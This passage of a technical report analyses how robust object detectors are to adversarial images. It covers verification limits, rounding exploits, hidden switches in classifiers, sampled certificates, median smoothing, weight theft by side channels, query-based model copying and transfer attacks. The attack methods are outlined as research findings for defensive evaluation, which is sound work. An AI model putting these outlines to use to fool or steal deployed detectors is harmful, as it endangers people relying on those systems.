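The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers a detector with several candidate boxes only if the same box always ranks first. Suppose the bounds put one box's confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8. Either could rank first, so the verifier has to check both. Looser bounds leave more boxes that could rank first, and the verifier has to check them all. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues still considered formal verification inapplicable to large detectors and datasets.

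### Real numbers and floating point

A typical proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't store 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1. A detector adds thousands of products for each neuron, and graphics processors may add them in a different order between runs.

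Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the real-number network are correct, but these bounds need not hold for the network that actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove this in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They also built image classifiers with a hidden switch that reacts to the order or precision of the additions. The designer of such a classifier can make the deployed version behave in any way, even though the real-number version behaves well. None of the verifiers they tested detected the switch.

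An attacker who can read the weights but not change them can't install such a switch, so this attack is outside the threat model here. It still matters to anyone who verifies a network downloaded from a stranger. The main attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) is closer to this threat model, because it leaves the network unchanged and constructs images that exploit the rounding. It succeeded against image classifiers that a verifier had certified as robust.

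Rounding errors are easier to catch in an "unsafe" answer than in a "safe" one. An "unsafe" answer can come with an altered image, which can be tested on the deployed detector. The verification competition runs such tests with a standard program for running networks. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong result and gains 10 for a right one. A "safe" answer covers infinitely many images, so no single run of the detector can confirm it.

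For a network without a hidden switch, a wide margin makes a harmful rounding error unlikely. In the 100-pixel box example, the proof allows each edge to move by 10 pixels, and the IoU stays above 0.5 up to about 14.6 pixels. Rounding would have to move the edges by more than another 4 pixels to cause a misdetection. A proof that only just reaches τ has no such margin. A verifier could require $A_I-\tau A_U$ to exceed a fixed positive number instead of zero, but this gives a guarantee only if someone has also proved a limit on the rounding error. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding errors have a known limit that a proof can include.

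## Can a full-size detector be guaranteed safe?

No published proof appears to show that an ordinary full-size detector is safe against every change within an L∞ budget. Researchers have instead proved properties of small networks that return a single box, given statistical guarantees against random noise, or altered the detector so that they could certify it.

### Memory and loose bounds

Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on a YOLO model with 640 × 640 images may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. They don't break the figure down, but a rough calculation for CROWN gives the same order of magnitude. CROWN bounds each output from below and above with linear formulas in the pixel values. Each formula has one coefficient for each of the 1,228,800 input values, which takes 4.9 MB at 4 bytes per coefficient. A model with 8,400 candidate boxes and 80 classes has 705,600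 outputs, because each box has four numbers for its position and size and one for each class. The lower bounds would therefore take about 3,500 GB, and the upper bounds would take the same amount.

A verifier could get around the memory limit by bounding a few outputs at a time and then discarding their formulas, but it would take much longer to run. Interval bound propagation needs no formulas and little more memory than ordinary runs of the network. However, its bounds are so loose that it never produced a proof even for the runway detector of Cohen and colleagues, which has at most six layers, a small fraction of the number in a full-size YOLO.

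A large number of parameters doesn't by itself prevent a proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN settled all 18 tests on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, 17 of them with proofs, though some tests let only a single pixel change. The competition also had six tests on a much smaller network with 1.2 million inputs, about as many as a 640 × 640 colour image has. The two tools that solved them found a counterexample every time, which shows that attacks work at that input size, but neither tool produced a proof.

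### Checking NMS without trying every case

A verifier that has a range for every output number must still work out which boxes NMS might keep. In the street photograph, the car has three boxes with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.47. If each score can move by 0.05, the top two can swap places, so NMS might keep either one and delete the other. Ten boxes with uncertain scores can come in 3.6 million orders. Lébé and colleagues say guarantees are hard to obtain for detectors because of NMS, IoU matching and box regression.

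Liu and colleagues' check avoids trying every order. It first looks for a good candidate box, meaning one that has the right label, a confidence of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the car's true box for every output in the range. It then considers every other box that could delete the good one, which requires the same label, at least as high a score and an overlap with the good box above the NMS limit of 0.45. If each of these boxes has an IoU of at least τ with the car's true box whenever it can delete the good box, the detector always finds the car, because NMS either keeps the good box or deletes it in favour of another box that correctly detects the car.

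The check correctly fails in the earlier example, where NMS keeps a badly placed box and discards a better one with a lower score.

The optimisation program Gurobi computes the bounds on the overlaps. The team avoids division the same way Elboher and colleagues do. The whole NMS check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

If the output ranges are correct, passing this check guarantees that the detector finds the object. A detector that fails may still find the object in every permitted image, because the check requires the same box to be good for all of them. For example, if one box is good for only half of the permitted images and its neighbour is good for only the other half, the detector always finds the object but the check fails.

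The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is narrower than this definition because it searches for possible deleters only among boxes whose label is uncertain. It would therefore miss a badly placed box that is certainly labelled "car". The definition and the proof cover that case, so the error may be only in the write-up.

### A reduced YOLO in the verification competition

The competition's YOLO benchmark checks only whether one of the raw boxes still predicts the object, so it leaves out NMS. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced YOLOv2's backbone with a much smaller one and trained the resulting network on attacked images. The network takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, which have 8,112 colour values, about 1/151 as many as a 640 × 640 image, and produces 845 candidate boxes. The benchmark's description gives no value for ε.

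These are the 2025 results on the 72 tests:

| Tool | Proved safe | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 98.6% |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 84.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 72.2% |
| PyRAT | 40 | 55.6% |

None of the tools found a counterexample. NNV came first, but it may have used its mode for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of small photographs in the same competition, NNV reported 190 of 200 tests as safe. The organisers counted 19 of those answers as wrong when they allowed a tiny rounding tolerance in checking the other tools' counterexamples. A sound verifier should not make so many mistakes, so α,β-CROWN's 61 is the more dependable count of worst-case proofs.

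The competition used the same network a year later. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list the benchmark with 72 tests again, but now in the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. The time limits total six hours, or five minutes per test on average, and a tool gains nothing by finishing early. α,β-CROWN won overall again. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second.

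Another YOLO benchmark has 39 tests in which the attacker can vary only two input numbers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both solved every test, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Restricting the attacker this much makes verification easier because a verifier can split the ranges of two inputs very finely, which is impossible with thousands of pixel values.

### Estimating the output range by sampling

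To handle full-size models, Liu and colleagues stopped requiring the output ranges to cover every permitted image. Their method adds random noise to an image and aims to show that the detector still finds a given object in at least a share 1 − α of the noisy versions. The resulting certificate can be wrong if the sampled versions are unrepresentative, but the probability of that is at most β.

The method first runs the detector on 30,000 noisy copies of the image and records the largest change $v_j$ in each output number $j$. It then draws a new batch of samples $x_i$ and finds a single factor $c$ that stretches all the recorded changes enough to include the new outputs:

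$$c = \max_{i,j} \frac{|F_j(x_i) - F_j(x_0)|}{v_j}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $F_j$ is the $j$-th output. Suppose that in the first batch a confidence score moved by at most 0.04 and a box's left edge by at most 2 pixels. In the new batch, the largest changes are 0.042 and 1.9 pixels. The ratios are 1.05 and 0.95, so $c$ is 1.05, and the final ranges are ±0.042 for the score and ±2.1 pixels for the edge.

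The new batch must contain at least

$$N \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha} + 2 + \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

samples. For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the three terms are 1,381.6, 2 and 1,059.7, so 2,444 samples are enough. With probability at least 99.9%, the ranges then contain the outputs for at least 99% of noisy images.

This formula is conservative. The ranges cover too few images only if none of the $N$ samples is among the 1% of noisy images that need the largest stretch. The probability of this is $0.99^N$, which falls below 0.001 at 688 samples.

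The number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula because the new batch determines only one number, $c$. By the same formula, estimating a separate limit for each output would take about a billion samples. Reducing α to allow only one failure in a million noisy images, with the same β, would take about 43 million.

### Removing impossible outputs

The resulting ranges include combinations that the network may never produce, such as the lowest score for one box together with the highest score for its neighbour. If the NMS check fails, it identifies one bad output $y$. The method then estimates the distance from $y$ to the nearest output the network can produce.

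The distance to the nearest sampled output is a poor guide, because with hundreds of thousands of output numbers even two genuine outputs can be far apart. The method therefore measures what is normal for genuine outputs. For each of 3,000 of them, it finds the nearest and farthest of ten other samples, at distances $B'$ and $A'$, and takes $C$ as the largest value of $B'/(A'-B')$. For the suspicious output $y$, it finds the smallest distance $B$ and the largest distance $A$ to 2,000 new samples and calculates

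$$d = \max\left\{\frac{B - C(A-B)}{1+2C},\ 0\right\}$$

If genuine outputs have distances of 9 and 12, then $C$ is 3. A suspicious output with distances of 10 and 12 gets $d = (10-6)/7$, or about 0.57, so the method removes a ball of that radius around that output from the range and repeats the NMS check. An output with distances of 9 and 12 gets $d = 0$, so the method can't exclude it.

Liu and colleagues used one round of this refinement because every further round weakens the guarantee. Setting α and β to 0.0099 for each stage gives 98% confidence overall that the detector finds the object in at least 98% of noisy images. The procedure requires 37,000 samples per object.

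If the check still fails after the last round, the method returns "unsafe" without producing an image that fools the detector. This result is closer in meaning to an exact verifier's "unknown" than to its "unsafe".

### Results on full-size YOLO models

The tests covered eight models from the YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 families, with NMS included. The noise was uniform, with limits of 1/255 and 2/255, and the 100 COCO images contained 527 objects. To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues drew a million further noisy versions for each object. The following counts for YOLO11x, one of the larger models, come from their percentages, at τ = 0.5:

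| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects robust in the random tests | 390 | 379 |
| Robust objects with a certificate | 370 | 323 |
| Other objects with a certificate | 4 | 2 |
| Certificates as a share of all 527 objects | 71% | 62% |

At the lower noise level, 137 objects were not robust, and doubling the noise added only 11. The detector had therefore probably missed most of these objects, or placed their boxes badly, even on the unaltered image.

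The four certificates for objects that were not robust are consistent with the 98% guarantee, which allows up to 20,000 failures in a million noisy images. A single failure was presumably enough to count an object as not robust.

For a whole scene, 98% is also fairly weak. If the car and the pedestrian in the street photograph each have a certificate, the detector might still miss at least one of them in up to 4% of noisy images. On video at 30 frames per second, with new noise in each frame, a detector with a 2% failure rate would miss an object about once every 1.7 seconds.

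The method took between 43 and 147 seconds, while the sampling approach it was compared with took between 444 and 618 seconds with a million samples and guaranteed only 86% at the same confidence. Changing the NMS check also lets the method certify that no false objects appear. In a small test on 10 images with three kinds of noise, it certified between 86% and 92% of the robust cases and none of the non-robust ones.

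### Random noise and chosen noise

A white-box attacker searches the permitted images for one that fools the detector, rather than picking one at random. Such an image can be so rare that random sampling would almost never find it, so a certificate that allows the detector to fail on 2% of noisy images doesn't rule it out.

As an earlier calculation showed, small changes add up when the attacker chooses their directions and mostly cancel when the directions are random. If a detection's raw score is a sum of $n$ pixel values, each with weight $w$, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can change it by $nw\varepsilon$. Independent uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$ per value, so the standard deviation of the score is $w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. The ratio is

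$$\frac{nw\varepsilon}{w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}} = \sqrt{3n} = \sqrt{3{,}686{,}400} = 1{,}920$$

for the 1,228,800 values of a 640 × 640 colour image.

Suppose the detector loses the car when the score drops by 1% of the largest drop the attacker can cause. The attacker can then hide the car with a hundredth of the perturbation budget. For random noise, the same drop is 19.2 standard deviations and has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰. The sampling method would find no failures and could correctly certify that the detector finds the car in more than 98% of noisy images, even though the attacker succeeds every time.

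The ratio is smaller if a few pixels matter much more than the others. For example, it is 173 if the score depends equally on 10,000 values and ignores the rest. Real detectors also aren't linear, so the figure of 1,920 is only an illustration.

The difference also seems large in practice. Liu and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps within the same budgets and compared the lowest IoU it reached with their certified lower bound. At τ = 0.5, the average absolute difference was between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the model and noise level. They treat a smaller difference as a sign of a tighter bound.

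That would be natural for a worst-case bound, which can never be above an attack's result, but these bounds are probably above PGD's results for most objects. The comparison method estimates the lowest IoU from random samples, and a competent attack should get well below that estimate. These estimates differed from PGD's results by even more than the bounds did, between 0.47 and 0.62. The random-sampling estimate is therefore most likely the highest, followed by the certified bound and then the attack's result. If so, an attacker with the weights can typically push the IoU far below its certified "lower bound" in only 20 steps.

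The mathematics works for any noise distribution that can be sampled independently. A tester could sample the results of PGD from random starting points. The guarantee would then cover future PGD runs with the same settings, but not an attacker who switches to a different loss.

### Why accept a probabilistic guarantee?

Liu and colleagues aim for robustness to realistic disturbances, such as sensor noise, and not to worst-case attacks. They argue that a network is acceptable for practical use if it withstands common noise with high probability, and that requiring robustness to every nearby image often makes the network perform much worse. LipSSD's lower accuracy on unaltered VOC images supports the second claim. Liu and colleagues also consider sampling the most practical way to verify a YOLO model in a reasonable time.

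This argument makes sense for a noisy camera, although a safety-critical system would need a failure rate far below 2%. It doesn't justify using the certificate against the attacker in this report's threat model, who can choose the noise.

### Median smoothing

Changing the detector makes it possible to get a worst-case guarantee from random samples. Chiang, Curry and colleagues proposed one such change, median smoothing, in *Detection as Regression* (2020). The new detector makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the original detector on all of them. It then puts the boxes in a consistent order and returns the median of each box coordinate across the copies.

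An attack of L2 length $r$ moves the centre of this cloud of noisy images by $r$. If $r$ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the attack can't change the share of copies with a given result by much. Let $q_p$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the results for one coordinate fall on the original image, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. For every change δ of length at most $r$,

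$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; \mathrm{median}(x+\delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

If $r$ equals σ, the limits are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose that for each edge of the 100-pixel box from the previous section, both percentiles lie within 10 pixels of the true position. Then no attack of length σ can move any median edge more than 10 pixels from the truth, so by the earlier calculation the IoU stays at or above 0.64.

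The guarantee covers every permitted change, including one that an attacker computes from the weights. The percentiles are estimated from samples, so there is a small risk that the certificate is wrong, like the β in the YOLO method. There is no equivalent of α, because the certificate covers all the permitted images. The guarantee also holds for detectors that use NMS, because the argument treats the whole detector as a black box.

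But the guarantee covers only the smoothed detector, so the operator has to use that one instead of the original. With 1,000 copies and 10 milliseconds per run, each image takes 10 seconds on one processor, which is too slow for a car.

The larger problem is that even a small change to every pixel uses a large L2 budget. Changing every value of a 640 × 640 colour image by one grey level gives an L2 length of about 4.3, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Covering this change with $r = \sigma$ would require noise with a standard deviation more than four times the full range from black to white, which would make everything in the picture unrecognisable. Setting $r = 3\sigma$ and using more extreme percentiles would still require a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the full range.

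Raising the ratio of radius to noise further quickly becomes impractical. At $r = 6\sigma$, the calculation depends on results that occur about once in a billion copies. Liu and colleagues give an example with this ratio, using a radius of 2/255 and noise of 1/765, and estimate that it needs about 3.9 billion samples. If that radius is an L2 length, as in the formula above, it is tiny, because changing a single colour value by two grey levels would use all of it.

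They also compared their method with median smoothing on 50 COCO images. Their certified IoU bounds were slightly closer to PGD's results, differing by 0.42 and 0.54 on average at the two noise levels, compared with 0.44 and 0.59 for median smoothing. These differences don't show which guarantee is stronger, because median smoothing covers every change within an L2 budget for an altered detector, while their method covers random noise for the original detector.

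### Comparing the guarantees

| Approach | Changes covered | Detector | Budget | Covers NMS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues | every permitted change | small networks with one box | L∞, including 0.0001 and 0.01 | no |
| VNN-COMP's reduced YOLOv2 | every permitted change, if the tool is sound | 52 × 52 images, 845 boxes | no value in the description | no |
| Liu and colleagues | at least 98% of random noise | unaltered full-size YOLO models | L∞, 1/255 and 2/255 | yes |
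| Median smoothing | every permitted change | full-size, but replaced by a median over noisy copies | L2, small compared with the noise | yes |

The NMS check in the YOLO method holds for every output in the range it receives. The overall result is probabilistic only because the method estimates that range by sampling. If a verifier could supply proven ranges instead, the same check would give a worst-case proof for the complete detector.

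Liu and colleagues took a small step in this direction with the runway network of Cohen and colleagues by replacing the sampled distances in the refinement with proven ones, which raised the certified IoU bounds. For a full-size YOLO, nobody has yet computed proven ranges narrow enough to pass the NMS check.

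## How realistic is this attacker?

This attacker needs the detector's weights and a way to change pixels after the camera has taken the picture. How hard these are to get depends on the product. An attacker has both if a website runs a published detector on pictures its users upload. They are harder to get if a car maker trains its own detector and installs it in a sealed computer, though someone with enough time and equipment might still get them.

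### Downloading the weights

Many developers publish the weights of their detectors. Winter and colleagues note that detectors trained on COCO are widely available, for example in the software library MMDetection. If a product runs one of these models unchanged, anyone who works out which model it is has white-box access.

Other companies fine-tune a published model on their own images, which changes the weights. An attacker then knows the architecture and the starting weights but not the final ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that organisations increasingly rely on pre-trained models in both ways.

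An attacker who has only the weights from before a detector was fine-tuned may still be able to mount a strong attack. When Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on unaltered photographs, adversarial images made with OSFD, probably computed for the old weights, remained almost as effective.

### Stealing the weights

An employee, a contractor or an intruder on the company's network could copy the weights file. DETR-R50 has 40 million weights, which take up about 160 MB at 4 bytes each, so the file fits on a memory stick.

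Someone who buys the product could also try to read the weights from its hardware. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out that companies increasingly run models on smart cameras, drones and cars, which untrusted users can take apart. The software doesn't reveal the weights, but the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it is processing.

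*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes one called BarraCUDA. The attacker knows the architecture, places a probe next to the processor of an Nvidia Jetson Nano (a small computer for embedded devices) and records the emissions while feeding in known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how the emissions would vary from input to input, then picks the value whose predictions best match the recordings. Collecting the recordings, about 15 million in total, took ten days.

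According to Qaiss and colleagues, earlier attacks of this kind recovered only a few weights, mostly from the first layers of small models. To see whether an attacker could recover a whole trained network, they simulated one who measures the leakage without noise. The attacker needed 5,000 recordings to make an equally accurate copy of an 8-layer image classifier and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to recover, 200,000 recordings were not enough, and the computation cost over $5,000.

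Rounding is one obstacle for the attacker. In the 16-bit format studied, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If a neuron's running sum is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't distinguish the weights that would produce these amounts. An attacker who only wants a working copy can tolerate many such errors, because the same rounding often removes their effect on the copy's output.

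With a realistic amount of noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings. Collecting them at BarraCUDA's rate would take about a week. The number of recordings also grows exponentially with depth, and the ResNet-50 backbone in many detectors is much deeper than ResNet-18. Exact recovery of a full-size detector by this method therefore seems infeasible for now.

A partial copy of a model is still useful to an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, retrained the rest, and ran PGD on this copy with a perturbation budget of 5/255. The more layers the copy shared with the original, the more often the attack also fooled the original. The same probably holds for a product whose developer fine-tuned only the last layers of a published model.

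### Copying a detector through its outputs

An attacker who can only submit images can use the detector's outputs to train a substitute. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *MEAOD* with a budget of 10,000 queries. Their attacker starts with unlabelled photographs and submits those for which the current substitute's predictions are least certain, either because the two most likely labels have similar scores or because the boxes for the same object are inconsistent. The attacker uses the boxes the detector returns as training labels, then searches the internet for pictures of rare classes, such as traffic cones, and submits the most suitable ones too.

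To keep the substitute model from learning the detector's mistakes, the attacker discards the detector's low-confidence answers and adds labels for objects that the substitute detects consistently across several sizes of the same picture.

The substitutes reached between 65% and 85% of the original detectors' mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. With randomly chosen photographs, they reached 55% to 72%. Knowing the architecture made little difference. For a YOLOv7 detector trained on COCO, a YOLOv7 substitute reached 65.3% of the original's mAP and a YOLOv5 substitute reached 65.1%. At the 2017 price of $0.001 per query, the 10,000 queries would cost $10, less than a hundredth of the cost of estimating a single gradient one value at a time.

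But perturbations that fool a substitute may not fool the original, even if the two models have similar mAP. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), a study of model theft, defines the thief's goal as matching the original's predictions on ordinary test images, which is roughly what mAP measures. An attacker needs the substitute to make the same mistakes as the original on altered images. Li, Shi and colleagues did not test whether their substitutes do this, and they say the substitutes can't learn enough about the original's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different answers.

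### Access in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues treat what attackers can do separately from what they know. The attacker in this threat model has what they call "testing data control", the ability to alter inputs to a finished model, and "query access". Other capabilities in their list, such as control over the training data, the weights or the source code, fall outside it. They divide knowledge into three levels:

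| Level | What the attacker knows | Example for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | everything, including the architecture and training data | a member of the development team |
| Gray-box | part of it, such as the architecture without the weights | someone who has identified the published model behind a product |
| Black-box | little or nothing, though queries may be possible | a customer of an online detection service |

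The taxonomy is inconsistent about whether the attacker Elboher and colleagues describe is gray-box or white-box. One of its gray-box examples is an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data, which would include anyone who downloads a published detector without its training images. But its section on white-box attacks requires only the architecture and parameters. The white-box definition is more useful here because computing gradients doesn't require the training data.

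Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. They acknowledge that the white-box assumptions are very strong, but say that studying white-box attacks helps to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences.

### Attacking without the exact model

Winter and colleagues measured how much an attack loses when the attacker has almost the right model. They computed TOG attacks on the YOLOv3 detector from TOG's own code and tried the images on MMDetection's YOLOv3 as well. The mAP scores were:

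| TOG attack | TOG's YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Any error | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| False objects | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Wrong label, second most likely | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Wrong label, least likely | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The attack that aims for any error lowered the first detector's score by 77 points and the second's by 16, about a fifth as much. The mislabelling attacks were a tenth as effective on the second detector. The two detectors have the same design and similar accuracy, so design and accuracy are not good guides to whether an attack will work on another detector. Some of the attacks' lost effect may come from image size rather than the weights, since TOG images work less well when a detector runs at a different input size.

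Resizing alone weakened AFOG to a similar extent. In the test described earlier, it raised DETR's mAP under attack from 13.23 to 66.56, compared with 80.3 on clean images. An attacker who has the exact weights therefore also needs to account for how the system prepares its images.

Unlike TOG and AFOG, OSFD was designed to transfer. It attacks the features inside the network instead of the final boxes, weakening those that matter most for an object and strengthening those nearby. The next table gives the percentage of mAP that each target model lost. Bold marks attacks where the target was one of the source models.

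| Target | Backbone | CAA, from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | OSFD, from YOLOv3 | OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | OSFD, from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | **92.1** | **91.3** | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | **95.7** | 90.7 | **95.7** | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8 | 85.5 | 77.6 | **99.4** |
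| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

CAA is highly effective against its two source models but weak against the newer detectors. OSFD, using YOLOv3 as its source model, reduced the mAP of every target except DINO by at least 84%. An attacker without the exact weights can therefore do nearly as much damage as one who has them, if the attack is good and the target isn't too different from the source model.

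The backbone seems to strongly affect how well an attack transfers between detectors. OSFD crafted on Faster R-CNN did the most damage to the three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, although two of them, FCOS and DETR, otherwise work quite differently. OSFD crafted on Mask R-CNN, the only other detector with a Swin backbone, did the most damage to DINO. Developers often start from the same published backbone weights, so an attacker who guesses the backbone may have a useful substitute even when the rest of the detector is secret.

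Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to vision transformers. The results for CAA and EBAD fit this conclusion better than those for OSFD. OSFD attacks generated on a convolutional network reduced the mAP of a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone by 85.5%.

### DINO's apparent robustness

DINO kept about 65 of its 89.6 mAP against OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues never computed an attack on DINO itself, and they give this as a partial explanation for its high scores. When Jayasundara and colleagues directly attacked a DINO with the same type of backbone, its mAP on COCO fell from 56.8 to 1.44.

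The toy detector from earlier shows how both results can be true. It computes its confidence in a car from z = 40x₁ − 60x₂ + 5. Suppose a second detector uses z = 60x₁ + 40x₂ − 45. On the image (0.50, 0.40), both have z = 1 and a confidence of 0.73. With a budget of 0.03, the best attack on the first detector lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which reduces its confidence to 0.12. The same altered image gives the second detector z = 0.4 and a confidence of 0.60, so it still reports the car. Lowering both pixels instead reduces the second detector's confidence to 0.12, so it is just as fragile as the first, but to a different perturbation.

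A failed transfer attack shows only that the substitute model and the target are vulnerable to perturbations in different directions. An attacker with white-box access doesn't need a substitute, because they can compute the target's vulnerable directions directly.

DINO's resistance also depends on which substitute the attacker picks. In the comparison by Jayasundara and colleagues, five attacks from substitute models left DINO-Swin-L with an mAP between 42.3 and 50.7, even though their budget of 16 grey levels was twice that of the direct attack. But when they computed their attention attack on DETR-R50 and applied it to DINO-R50, which has the same type of backbone, the mAP fell from 49.2 to 12.19. When they computed it on DINO-R50 and applied it to DETR-R50, the mAP fell from 42.1 to 12.35.

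The DINO models in these two tests have different backbones, so the results don't isolate the effect of the substitute. But they make it hard to conclude that the DINO design itself resists transfer. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that attributes transfer to two factors, the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Either can lead to a low transfer rate, and the only way to tell them apart is to attack the target directly.

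### Reaching the pixels

The simplest way to control a detector's input is to supply the file. Someone who uploads a picture to a website that screens images can change any pixel without breaking into anything.

A camera feed is harder to reach. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) assumes either an attacker who intercepts the video on its way to the classifier or malware already on the system. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) demonstrates interception on the kind of network that carries video inside a car. Its tool sits between the camera and the driver-assistance software and can replace whole frames, a horizontal stripe, or a patch that contains a traffic sign. The researchers ran an object detector on every frame to simulate how a car would respond to a fake stop sign or red light.

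An attacker who can edit the video doesn't need weights or gradients, because pasting in a picture of a stop sign is enough to fool the detector. Such an attacker can make changes much larger than 8/255, so a small perturbation is worth the trouble only if a person or another program might notice a larger one. For example, someone watching a security camera's live picture would notice if a person were erased from it, but not if a faint texture were added.

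Speed is another problem on live video, where the attacker has 33 milliseconds per frame at 30 frames per second. On the hardware that Winter and colleagues used, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. A live attack would have to use one perturbation computed in advance to work on many images, which usually does less damage than one made for each image.

An attacker who put a sticker on the camera lens would avoid the network entirely. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) fooled an image classifier this way, but the camera's optics blur anything on the lens into dots, which lack the fine patterns that most attacks depend on.

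### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers commonly use simple tactics in practice, and that this is why companies have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients.

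They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The detector works partly from images of the pages. Vassilev and colleagues report that 100 of these pages were adversarial and that their makers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

The best-documented attacks on vision systems also use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition checks of the company ID.me in the second half of 2020, by people who used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later got fake driving licences past the same service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

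Apruzzese and colleagues explain this with economics, arguing that an attacker picks the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Query counts leave out the human time such an attack takes. Only three of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 gave a cost in money.

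This evidence has gaps, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in the closing slides of their 2023 talk that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. The phishing sample contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A good gradient attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would not be in the sample. Incident reports can also miss such attacks. If a faint perturbation hid a pedestrian from a detector, investigators would probably record an ordinary miss unless someone had kept the exact image and compared it with a clean one.

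Later repetitions of the claim don't necessarily add evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, says that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

### Why assume full access anyway?

Keeping a detector's weights secret is a weak defence because leaked weights cannot be made secret again. All units of a product usually run the same weights, so one leaked file exposes every unit. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure when everything except a short key is public, and the owner can replace a stolen key in minutes. Replacing a detector means retraining, testing and reinstalling it, and an attack like OSFD may still work on the new version.

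Getting the weights is also the hardest part. Once an attacker has them, TOG takes less than two seconds per image, and people who could not have invented the attack can run it using published code. The lack of known gradient attacks in practice may be due more to the difficulty of getting the weights than to the difficulty of the attack itself. If so, a leak could quickly make these attacks more attractive.

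Protecting a detector from a very capable attacker makes it less accurate on clean images, which affects every user. The robust Faster R-CNN of Li, Chen and Hu, for example, lost about 11 points of mAP on such images. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are also valuable, because such attackers are more common. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers could reasonably spend its money on limiting suspicious queries, as long as it doesn't describe the result as robustness to an attacker with full access.

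Which attacker to assume should depend on how people will use the detector. If a product uses a published model and accepts uploaded files, any user has full access. If a car uses a private model, an attacker today is more likely to put a sticker on a stop sign or a bag over it. But the car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and its maker would have to keep the weights secret that whole time.
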